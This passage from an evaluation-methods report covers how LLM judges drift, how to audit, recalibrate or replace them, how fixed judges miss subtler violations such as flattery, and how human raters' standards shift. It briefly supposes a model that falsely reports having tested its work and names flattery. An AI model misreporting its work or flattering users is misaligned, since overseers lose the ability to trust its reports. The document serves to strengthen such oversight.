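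| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 1.00, then 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73, then 0.24 | 59% |

Qwen's shift is the clearest, at roughly half a point on its scoring scale. Gemma's average does not show its opposite shifts on weak and strong proposals. Gemma became 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest.

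Mistral's average means little, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals in the wider pool the same score. Its written reasons were still specific to each proposal, so a team that spot-checked them would have noticed nothing wrong. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the sound ones. The failure came when it turned its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores.

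The 59% figure is weaker evidence that the judge had stopped working than the 93% figure, which doesn't depend on tie-breaking. Two unrelated selections of 30% would differ in about 70% of their members, so the new Mistral's selection looks close to a random draw, but the old Mistral was also noisy and replaced 38% of its own top 30% when it scored the pool a second time. Many scores were tied, so the 59% also depends on the tie-breaking method. Another calculation in the same paper puts the turnover for all three changes between 34% and 52%, which is inconsistent with 59%.

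The newer version was better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones in two of the three families. The new Gemma's scores also matched the human reviewers' ratings more closely than those of any of the other five judges. But it ranked the proposals so differently from the old Gemma that its scores could not continue the old Gemma's series.

Zhang and Yang tested whether differences in knowledge of the research explained the gap between older and newer judges. They gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts about each proposal. This changed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts in the same format changed it at least as much. The facts covered few of the proposals' flaws, so expert notes might have changed the gap more.

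The researchers later tested two changes of hosted judge on the same anchors. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash. Five changes are too few to show whether newer judges are more often stricter or more lenient, but they do show that newer judges are not always stricter.

### Accuracy across sizes and releases

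Yang and colleagues tested whether upgrading a judge makes its verdicts more accurate. They used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. Three of their four datasets contain pairs of answers, with the better one chosen by people: 419 deliberately tricky pairs from LLMBar, 894 from PandaLM and 1,997 from Chatbot Arena. The fourth has 200 answers to technical questions, each with a human grade on a three-level scale.

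They compared each judge with the next one up on the three sets of pairs, making 18 tests. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant gains came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the 4-billion-parameter version, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax tests was significant even before correction, and neighbouring releases never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points. No single judge was best on all four datasets.

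The Qwen3 comparison concerns size, so it is more relevant to choosing a bigger judge than to replacing an old one. The MiniMax comparison is closer to an ordinary upgrade, but two equally accurate judges can still give different verdicts. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 pairs, and each gets right the 20 that the other gets wrong. They then disagree on 40 pairs. If the 20 pairs that only the new judge gets right mostly involve one tested model, that model's score will change when the judge does.

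The order and length of answers also affected the larger judges less, but still had some effect. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs did little to make up for a weak judge. The smallest Qwen3 mostly repeated its mistakes, so its accuracy on the LLMBar pairs rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

### Three kinds of judge change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an answer as

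*s* = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*).

Here *z* is a list of the judge's assessments of the answer on separate criteria, such as accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The weights *w* determine how much each criterion counts, *b* is how generous the judge is overall, and *g* turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these, and each kind of change needs a different response.

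| Kind of change | What has changed | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted scale | General generosity, *b* | Scores rise or fall together and the order stays the same | Recalibrate |
| Changed order | The weights, *w* | Some answers overtake others, beyond what reruns of one judge produce | Rescore the old answers, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | The conversion to a score, *g*, has become nearly flat | Most answers get the same score | Do not adopt the new judge |

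Recalibrating means converting old scores into the scores the new judge would have given. This is usually done with a curve fitted to answers that both judges have scored, and the conversion never reverses the order of two answers. Here are five invented answers, scored for honesty out of ten by an old judge and three possible replacements.

| Answer | Old judge | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
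|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Average | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The average rises by one point in every case, so you can't tell from the average which kind of change occurred. With the shifted scale, adding 1 to each old score gives exactly the new scores.

With the changed order, adding 1 to each old score gives the right average but gets individual scores wrong. A gets 4 instead of 6, and D gets 7 instead of 5. No curve that always rises can fix this, because the old judge put B above A and the new one puts A above B. A curve that rises and falls could match these five answers, but it would fail on a sixth answer with an old score of 3 and a new score of 4, because it would have to convert 3 to both 6 and 4. The old score doesn't contain the information that separates A from the sixth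 answer, such as how openly each admits uncertainty.

This can reverse a conclusion about models. Suppose A and C came from last year's model and B and D from this year's. After adding 1, honesty appears to have risen from 5 to 6, but by the new judge's scores it fell from 6.5 to 4.5.

If the new judge gives a 6 to everything the old judge scored from 3 to 6, a curve can convert the old scores into the new ones, but only by discarding the differences among the old scores in that range. No curve can recover those differences from the new scores, because they are all 6.

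Zhang and Yang's data broadly follow this pattern. A correction fitted to 40 of the ordinary proposals typically removed about three quarters of the average gap between the two Qwen versions. With Gemma, where the order had changed, a correction fitted to 80 proposals typically removed only a quarter. A straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap from one proposal to another in each family.

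Real changes of judge, however, don't fall neatly into one kind. Zhang and Yang test for a changed order by checking whether the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with its own rerun. All three families meet that condition, including Qwen, whose change they treat mainly as a shift in scale. Their best evidence for this is that the gaps for individual proposals hardly repeated when both Qwen versions scored the pool again, while Gemma's repeated strongly. Much of Qwen's reordering was therefore probably noise. Evaluators who have kept the old answers should still rescore them whichever kind of change the test suggests, and recalibrate only when rescoring is impossible.

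### The replacement procedure

1. Before the new judge scores anything that matters, have both judges score an anchor set.
2. Run both judges on all the answers from one full round.
3. Rescore the stored answers from every earlier round with the new judge.
4. Publish the old judge's series and the new judge's series.
5. Mark where the judge changed, and record the details.

The audit in the first step takes 192 calls with 48 anchors, two judges and two runs each. Zhang and Yang first look for lost resolution, and reject the new judge if more than half of its scores are identical or if it barely separates good anchors from bad ones. The share of identical scores is the more dependable sign, since the separation test caught the broken judge only about half the time when they repeatedly resampled the Mistral anchors. Next they check the order against reruns. If the order has held but more than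 10% of pass-or-fail decisions have changed, they recalibrate.

The researchers chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so they are rules of thumb. They did not use the GPT and DeepSeek changes to set the thresholds. For those changes, the audit found that the new judges worked but needed recalibration, and the researchers reached the same conclusion on later inspection. But the audit can understate a problem. Switching to GPT-5.5 changed 12.5% of the decisions on anchors and 33% on the wider pool, and recalibration reduced the 33% only to 19%.

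The test for identical scores needs adapting when a judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, as judges of refusals and flattery often do. If 95% of a model's answers are free of flattery, a good judge will give the same verdict on 95% of them. An anchor set with equal numbers of flattering and acceptable answers avoids this problem, because a judge that gives nearly all of them the same verdict is no longer telling the two kinds apart.

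The overlap run in the second step fills in the four combinations of model and judge for the current change, as long as nothing else changes at the same time. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), the grading procedure changed along with the judge. Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 conversational exams from the finished transcripts, whereas GPT-5.2 had originally updated its grade after every turn. Only 35% of the grades matched exactly. Regrading with GPT-5.2 itself showed that the difference came from the procedure and not from the judge.

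If the new judge needs different instructions, the old judge should also score the same answers with those instructions, so that readers can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the new version. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many of a judge's replies the parser could read and how it handled the rest, because a new judge may format its verdicts differently.

### Rescoring the archive

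Rescoring the stored answers gives every model in the series a score from the same judge, and the new series can go back to the first version even if the old judge is no longer available. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same stored answers from the 37 models in the HELM benchmark. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

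They also found that rescoring only the answers made models look less toxic than rescoring both the answers and the prompts. Benchmarks of this type report toxicity separately for toxic and harmless prompts, and the same classifier had sorted the prompts years earlier. Under the 2023 version, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. An evaluator should therefore rescore everything the old judge labelled, including prompts and any examples it helped to select.

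Cost is rarely a good reason not to rescore old answers with the new judge. Sunkavalli made 110,571 scoring calls for about $460. At that rate, rescoring 1,000 answers from each of ten model versions would cost about $42. The replies to those calls were very short and often came from cheap models, so a judge that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

A new judge might also be less accurate on old answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges trained on newer models' answers were almost as accurate on older models' answers as judges trained on those older answers, and sometimes more accurate. The judges had to pick the correct answer to maths and multiple-choice questions, so the result may not extend to judging honesty.

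A newer judge may know about events that happened after the old model answered, and so mark as false a statement that was true at the time. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, GPT-5 could name the journal for four of the finance papers from their titles and authors alone. Telling the judge when each answer was written should help, as long as the evaluator does so in every round.

An invented example shows why the report should include both series. The figures are the share of answers flagged as flattering, and the old judge was retired after round 3.

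| Round | Old judge | New judge | How the new judge's figure arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 21% | Rescored |
| 2 | 12% | 18% | Rescored |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | Overlap run |
| 4 | | 13% | Scored at the time |

An author who joined the old judge's first three figures to the new judge's fourth would report a rise from 10% to 13%, even though the new judge's figures fall from 15% to 13%. Keeping the old column lets readers check earlier reports and see that the figures fell over the first three rounds under both judges.

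A chart should show the two series as separate lines. The note at the break should list both judges and their versions, the date, the audit results, and any answers the new judge could not score.

### When rescoring is impossible

Sometimes the old answers no longer exist, perhaps because the evaluator saved only totals or had to delete users' conversations. The evaluator can still recalibrate the old average if both judges have scored the same anchors and ranked them in the same order. The corrected figure needs a wider margin of error than a rescored one, and recalibration requires more anchors than the audit does. When Zhang and Yang fitted a correction for Qwen to 24 anchors, it overshot and left a slightly larger gap than before.

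If the order has changed, it is better to end the old series and start a new one. Another option is to keep the old judge if it is open-weight, but keeping a hosted one only postpones the problem. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Pozzobon and colleagues advise maintainers of public benchmarks to remove results they can't rescore or flag them as outdated. For a series over time, flagging seems better because removing the first version's score would remove the starting point.

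A new judge may also refuse to score some archived answers. In Li's experiments, a content filter stopped the judge from rescoring three of 1,498 assistants' answers, and Li kept their old scores. Losing three ordinary answers hardly matters, but an archive of responses to dangerous requests could lose many more, and probably the worst ones, which would make old models look safer. The evaluator should then compare all versions only on prompts where the new judge scored every version's answer, and report how many prompts this excludes.

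### How far the evidence reaches

These findings about newer judges come mostly from research proposals, essays and general preferences between answers, and they may not hold for honesty or flattery. They held only partly even for code review. When Zhang and Yang gave the same six open-weight judges 48 short programs, half with a planted bug, the two Qwen versions gave almost the same scores. The new Mistral was much more lenient than the old one, but it used a normal range of scores. A team that tracks both refusals and flattery therefore needs anchors for each.

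Judgments of harm offer some evidence that changes in rank order matter for values too. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) compared versions 1 and 5 of the toxicity classifier behind Google's Perspective. Version 1 performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers had corrected this by version 5. The correction was a clear improvement, but it affected some texts far more than others, so no single curve could have converted the old scores into new ones.

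Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight evaluators on the same answers to harmful requests. Under one method of attack, the HarmBench classifier marked 4.4% of Llama 2's answers as harmful and 1.9% of Llama 3's, though that gap could be chance. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, flagging 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and found little difference between the models. The moderation tool had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, while the HarmBench classifier had missed fake news and fake reviews. Two separate tools probably differ more than an old and a new version of one judge would. But a new version that defined harm differently could reverse a comparison in the same way, which is a reason to include both refusals that name dangerous things and mild misinformation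 among the anchors.

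## Recognising when models have outgrown a fixed judge

A fixed judge can still distort a comparison over time, because its error rate depends on the answers it scores. Suppose a judge nearly always detects gushing praise but often misses flattery that consists of leaving out the weak points of a user's plan. If newer models flatter less in the first way and more in the second, the judge will flag fewer answers even though the models flatter as much as before. Rescoring an anchor set of old answers won't reveal the problem, because their scores won't change.

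Most of the evidence on models outgrowing fixed judges comes from questions with a right answer, such as maths problems, but the arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no verdict.

### A false improvement

Two numbers describe how well a judge detects violations, meaning answers that break whatever standard the series tracks. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. The observed rate is then

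observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true),

and solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests that miss some cases and raise some false alarms.

In this invented example, 10% of a model's answers are violations in both years, and the judge's specificity stays at 98%. The violations become subtler, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%.

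| Per 1,000 answers | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 100 |
| Violations the judge flags | 90 | 60 |
| Acceptable answers the judge flags | 18 | 18 |
| Observed rate | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The observed rate falls by 3 points although the true rate has not changed. Correcting the second year's figure with the old sensitivity makes it worse:

(0.078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.058 / 0.88 = 6.6%.

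With the correct sensitivity, the divisor is 0.58 and the result is 10%. An evaluator who carefully measured the judge's error rates in year 1 and reused them would therefore report that violations had fallen by a third.

A fixed judge's overall sensitivity can fall even if it detects each kind of violation as well as before. If it catches 90% of blatant violations and 40% of subtle ones, its overall sensitivity is 90% when all violations are blatant and 60% when two in five are blatant and the rest are subtle.

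Two common checks would barely reveal the problem. The judge's agreement with the truth falls from 97.2% of answers in year 1 to 94.2% in year 2, which still looks excellent. A human review of only the flagged answers would find that 83% are real violations in year 1 and 77% in year 2. Missed violations rise from 10 to 40, but this review cannot find them because the judge passed those answers.

Specificity can change too. A newer model might responsibly discuss dangerous subjects that its predecessor refused to discuss, and a crude judge might flag those discussions. If specificity had also fallen to 95% in year 2, the observed rate would have been 10.5%, and the two errors would have almost cancelled out.

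*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most evaluation software for treating the judge's verdicts as the truth or applying rough corrections. Its method builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of answers. This suits a judge that is good at spotting blatant violations but poor at spotting subtle ones, though evaluators still have to determine how accurate it is on each.

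### Judges trained on older models' answers

Singh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured how much accuracy a judge loses when the models it scores improve. They used weak and strong models as stand-ins for old and new ones. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, the weak models got 17% to 26% right and the strong ones 42% to 50%.

Each test item consisted of a question and two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong. The judge scored only if it picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained three open-weight models of 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three training methods. They trained each combination of model and method once on weak models' answers and once on strong models' answers, which gave nine matching pairs of judges.

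They defined four measures. The table shows the results in percentage points for maths problems that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Calculation | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | Weak-trained judge: accuracy on strong answers minus accuracy on weak ones | −6.2 to −0.9 | −3.6 |
| Refresh advantage | Strong answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | +0.3 to +7.6 | +4.1 |
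| Backward compatibility | Weak answers: strong-trained judge minus weak-trained judge | −3.3 to +2.1 | −1.1 |
| Compatibility shift | Strong-trained judge: accuracy on weak answers minus accuracy on strong ones | −3.4 to +1.9 | −1.6 |

All nine weak-trained judges did worse on strong answers. One version of the 24-billion-parameter judge fell the most, from 71.4% on weak answers to 65.2% on strong ones. Its strong-trained counterpart scored 71.1% on strong answers and 68.5% on weak ones, so training on newer answers recovered most of the loss but moderately reduced backward compatibility.

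Outdated training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same three models also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on strong answers when they judged without being trained to do so. This matters for most evaluators, who prompt a general-purpose model without training it as a judge. The loss also depends on the subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that rely more on knowledge, weak-trained judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points.

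The researchers also tried continual training, in which a weak-trained judge gets one further round of training on strong answers. They write that this nearly closes the gap to a judge trained on strong answers from the start for two of the three models, but their detailed results for new questions don't support that. The extra training improved accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points for one judge, 0.7 for another and nothing for the third, and left all three between 3.7 and 4.3 points behind their strong-trained counterparts. On weak answers, it left two judges half a point ahead of those counterparts and the third nearly 2 points behind. Continual training therefore seems a poor substitute for training a new judge on strong answers, though it was also much shorter.

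New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than stronger answers did. Judges were about 5 points less accurate, on average, on questions missing from their training data than on familiar questions with new answers, and the largest drop was 10 points. Adding prompts to a long series of evaluations may therefore reduce a trained judge's accuracy more than adding a new model would.

These results are only a rough guide to how judges age. The strong models were often larger as well as newer, and both groups are far weaker than today's best models. But all nine trained judges and all three untrained ones did worse on the strong models' answers, which is fairly good evidence that answers from better models are harder to judge.

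### Questions the judge can't answer

A fixed judge probably struggles with stronger models partly because it doesn't know the correct answers itself. Judges agree with human markers much less often on questions they would get wrong. Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person largely solves this, while an answer the judge wrote itself helps only if it could already answer the question. When the judge knows most of the answers, its overall agreement with human markers can hide the weakness. But as the tested models improve, the questions on which they still differ will increasingly be ones the judge can't answer.

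*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, at worst, the judge ranks models in reverse order. For example, a judge might mark 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. A shares the judge's wrong answer on 15 questions, so it scores 95. B shares the wrong answer on only 5, so it scores 85. B is the better model, but it scores lower because the judge marks it wrong on every question where it corrects the judge's mistake.

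Real models don't differ so neatly. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B mark the ten best models on a public leaderboard in this way, the resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed. Llama itself answered 79% of the questions correctly.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found a related bias in favour of models that resemble the judge. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions twice, once as multiple choice and once for a written answer. Nine judges then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice results showed how similar each model was to each judge, using the formula

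similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree by chance. For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.42. (The full measure also takes account of how confident each model is in each option.)

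Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With multiple-choice accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged its small relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. Yet on the multiple-choice version, Llama was right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. Some of the remaining correlation may reflect real quality, since multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the written answers were.

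In a series over time, a score can therefore rise because the tested model has become more like the judge, for example if the developer switched to training data similar to the judge's. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, so two strong judges that agree may both be wrong.

The human labels used to check a judge can have a similar problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts had scored the other 39. Most of the reported agreement was therefore between models from one family. The paper lists both facts as limitations. In a series on values, an evaluator who let a model label most of the new answers could easily miss a blind spot shared by the judge and the labelling model.

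### How many human labels a judge can save

If a judge's error rates change with every model, people have to label some of each new model's answers. Dorner and colleagues asked how much of this labelling the judge can still save. They considered prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to correct the judge's scores, much as Sunkavalli did with the essays.

Suppose the judge flags 7.8% of 10,000 answers. People label 500 other randomly chosen answers and find violations in 10.2%, while the judge flags 8.0% of the same 500. The judge's rate is 2.2 points too low on this sample, so the evaluator adds 2.2 to 7.8 and gets 10.0%. The evaluator doesn't need to assume anything about the judge's sensitivity, because the sample measures the judge's total error on this model's own answers.

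How many human labels the judge saves depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best weighting of the two sources, the evaluator needs 1 − *ρ*² times as many human labels as without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method based on the same kind of random samples can do better. Here is the reduction for the invented judge, along with a third case in which the year 2 judge scores a model whose true violation rate is only 2%.

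| Case | Judge's agreement with the truth | *ρ*² | Human labels needed to match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, 10% violations | 97.2% | 0.72 | About 280 |
| Year 2, 10% violations | 94.2% | 0.42 | About 580 |
| Year 2 judge, 2% violations | 97.2% | 0.22 | About 780 |

The first and last rows have the same agreement, but the judge saves over 70% of the labels in one and little more than 20% in the other. This illustrates one of the paper's main warnings, that a high agreement rate is weak evidence of a judge's usefulness. With agreement *r*, the judge's score for a model can be off by as much as 1 − *r* in either direction. Without further assumptions, only models more than 2 × (1 − *r*) apart are certain to be ranked correctly. At 94.2% agreement that is 11.6 points, far more than the gap between most successive versions.

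The paper's best-known result is that a judge no better than the model it scores can save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it produces. This holds if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer, because *ρ*² is then at most 0.5. A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, for example, the evaluator might need as little as a quarter of the labels.

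For values, this limit may apply more often than talk of better and worse models suggests. In the last row of the table, 98% of the model's answers are acceptable, so a judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with the truth 98% of the time. The judge in the example agrees only 97.2% of the time, so the limit applies to it. When violations are rare, even a capable judge can be less accurate than one that passes everything, because a few false alarms can outnumber the violations it catches.

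Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on two real benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters, the saving was always less than half. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, it exceeded half only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a firm verdict increased the saving somewhat, taking it slightly above half for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for models close to the judge's level or above it.

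### Is checking easier than answering?

The main argument for keeping an old judge is that people can often check work they couldn't have done themselves. Similarly, a judge that can run a program doesn't need to know how to write it. Dorner and colleagues accept this exception, and say their limit can fail to hold when judging is much easier than the task or when there is plenty of data for training a specialized judge. Narrow instructions and answer keys also make judging easier, so an evaluator can use them to keep a judge useful for longer.

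A fixed judge should remain reliable for some values as models improve. Even a modest judge, for example, can tell whether a reply declines a request outright. Detecting refusals becomes harder if newer models refuse partially, by giving a general overview without the one step the user needs, because the judge then has to know what a full answer would contain.

Judging flattery takes little knowledge when a model compliments the user, but recognising that it has agreed with a false belief requires knowing that the belief is false. If the prompts are fixed, someone can write a note for each one explaining what is wrong with the user's claim, and the judge can use these notes in every later round. The notes need careful checking, since a wrong one can make the judge mark good answers as bad.

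The argument is probably weakest when it comes to judging a model's honesty about its own work. If a model works for hours and then reports that it tested everything, the judge can't tell from the report whether that is true. Nobody can write the answer key in advance, because it depends on what the model did. The judge needs the full record of the work and has to be able to follow it, which gets harder as the work becomes more advanced.

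Some value judgments have no agreed answer. Reasonable people may disagree, for example, about whether a reply is tactful or evasive. A judge's sensitivity and specificity are then undefined until someone decides whose verdict counts as correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this kind of disagreement, and one of its measures compares the distribution of human ratings with that of the judge's ratings instead of reducing each to a single verdict. A fixed judge's ratings could diverge from the human distribution on newer answers without any one rating being clearly wrong.

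Expert judgment can also be hard to imitate even when the task is a formal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body, and another model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners'. One exam is weak evidence, but it suggests that marking criteria aren't always enough for a model to grade as experts do.

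Narrow instructions also have a drawback, because a judge that looks only for listed kinds of flattery will keep detecting those reliably but miss any new kind. Its specificity stays stable while its sensitivity falls, which produces the false improvement in the invented example. The evaluator can add new kinds to the list, but that creates a new judge, so the evaluator must rescore earlier answers. It is therefore best to treat a narrow judge's result as a rate for the listed behaviours, and to have people read some answers each year without the list.

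### Signs of an obsolete judge

| Sign | How to look for it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| More violations among the answers that the judge passed | Have people label a random sample of those answers every round | The people have become stricter |
| Agreement with people holds on the anchors but falls on the newest model's answers | Have people label new answers along with the anchors | The new answers include more borderline cases |
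| A stronger judge flags more and more violations that the fixed judge passes | Have both judges score every version's answers | The stronger judge is biased against the newer model's style |
| The observed rate is close to the judge's false alarm rate | Compare the observed rate with 1 − specificity | Violations have really become rare |
| Tested models can answer questions that the judge can't | Put the test questions to the judge | This matters little if the judge has a good answer key |

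The first sign is the most direct. In the invented example, violations make up 1.1% of the passed answers in year 1 and 4.3% in year 2. People who label 300 passed answers each year can expect to find about 3 violations in year 1 and 13 in year 2, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. Reviewing flagged answers is quicker because there are fewer of them, but it mainly reveals false alarms.

The fourth sign can be ambiguous. With a specificity of 98%, the judge would flag about 2% of answers even if there were no violations. An observed rate of 2.5% might mean that the model now commits almost no violations or that the judge misses almost all of them, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. A rate clearly below 2% means that the judge's specificity is higher than the evaluator assumed.

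A new model winning nearly every comparison is weaker evidence that the judge is obsolete, because the reference model may just be much worse than the new model.

### What to do about it

Fresh human labels are the best remedy because they measure the judge's errors on the answers being judged. In year 2 of the example, people could label all 78 flagged answers and a random 300 of the 922 passed ones. They would expect 60 violations in the first group and 13 in the second. Scaling the 13 up to all 922 passed answers gives about 40 missed violations, so the estimated rate is 100 in 1,000, which matches the true rate. These 378 labels give about as precise an estimate as labelling 530 of the 1,000 answers at random.

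The people should label the answers before they see the judge's verdicts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that asking people to correct a judge's output encourages them to approve it without checking it properly. If they mostly accept the judge's output, their labels will repeat the misses the labels are meant to reveal.

Expert labels may also become hard to get. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions scored by human experts, notes that adding newer models becomes less feasible as the organization loses access to the experts who did the first round. New experts would give somewhat different scores, so comparing new models with old ones would require repeating the whole study. Teams that rely on doctors or lawyers for repeated rounds should budget for their time in advance, or keep the number of labels per round small enough to sustain.

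When new labels are impossible to get, the evaluator can publish a range of possible true rates. If the judge's sensitivity in year 2 could be between 50% and 90%, and its specificity is still 98%, an observed rate of 7.8% means the true rate is between 6.6% and 12.1%. That range includes last year's 10%, so the evaluator can't claim an improvement.

Another response is to give the judge more ways to check an answer. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that reach a verdict through explicit checking steps, whereas ordinary judges only read the material they are given. Such a judge might be able to confirm that an assistant ran its tests. It is harder to freeze, though, because its verdicts may depend on search results, software tools or other models that change over time. For a long series of comparisons, it would be safer to store everything the judge looked up along with each verdict.

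If none of this is enough, the evaluator has to replace the judge, do an overlap run and rescore the archive. It is worth first having people label some stored answers from each earlier round, including answers that the old judge passed. The number of misses in each round shows roughly when the judge began to fall behind, and so which published improvements need correcting.

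## Keeping human raters' standards comparable over the years

Human labels are the usual check on a judge. People label the anchor set, count the violations that the judge misses, and settle cases where two judges disagree. Stored labels can't change, so Li could use them as anchors for a judge. But an evaluator who collects new labels every year relies on people to apply the same standard each time, and there is good evidence that they don't.

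### Votes on models that had not changed

The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1,260,967 blind votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on 2,231 pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. They compared votes on each pair only with votes on the same pair at other times, so stronger or weaker models joining the Arena could not produce a trend.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average share of 17.1%. The rise is also visible without a statistical model. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

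The month-by-month estimates put the rise at 17.8 points by August 2024. The figure of 1.71 points a month mostly describes 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast, so multiplying it by the study's 15 months would give too high a total, about 26 points. The August estimate is uncertain because traffic and rejections both jumped in the last week of the data. Without that week, the rise is 1.56 points a month.

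Comparative verdicts were more stable. The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among voters who chose an answer, about two thirds chose the stronger model's, and in 2024 that share had no trend. The 95% range for its total change that year is −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when votes were few and covered few models, and it never fully recovered. The evidence that comparisons stay stable therefore comes mainly from eight months of 2024.

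A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of rejections across all votes, including those on new models, was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Voters' standards had risen about as fast as the models had improved, so the share of rejections alone does not show the improvement.

### Testing other explanations

In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's model of a vote, a voter rejects both answers when neither reaches the voter's threshold. If the two AI models stay fixed, rejections can become more common for three reasons. Voters can raise their thresholds. They can read more closely and notice more flaws, so the same answer seems worse. Or the answers themselves can get worse for some outside reason, such as harder prompts. The researchers tested several outside reasons, and also whether harsher voters had replaced the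 earlier ones.

| Possible cause | Test | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| | Main estimate | 1.71 |
| People asked harder questions | Adjust for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| | Use only easy, single-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Providers served the fixed models differently | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
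| | Use only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| The website changed | Compare votes only within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Very active voters dominated | Leave out the most active 1% | 1.65 |
| New voters replaced old ones | Compare each voter only with themselves | 1.90 |

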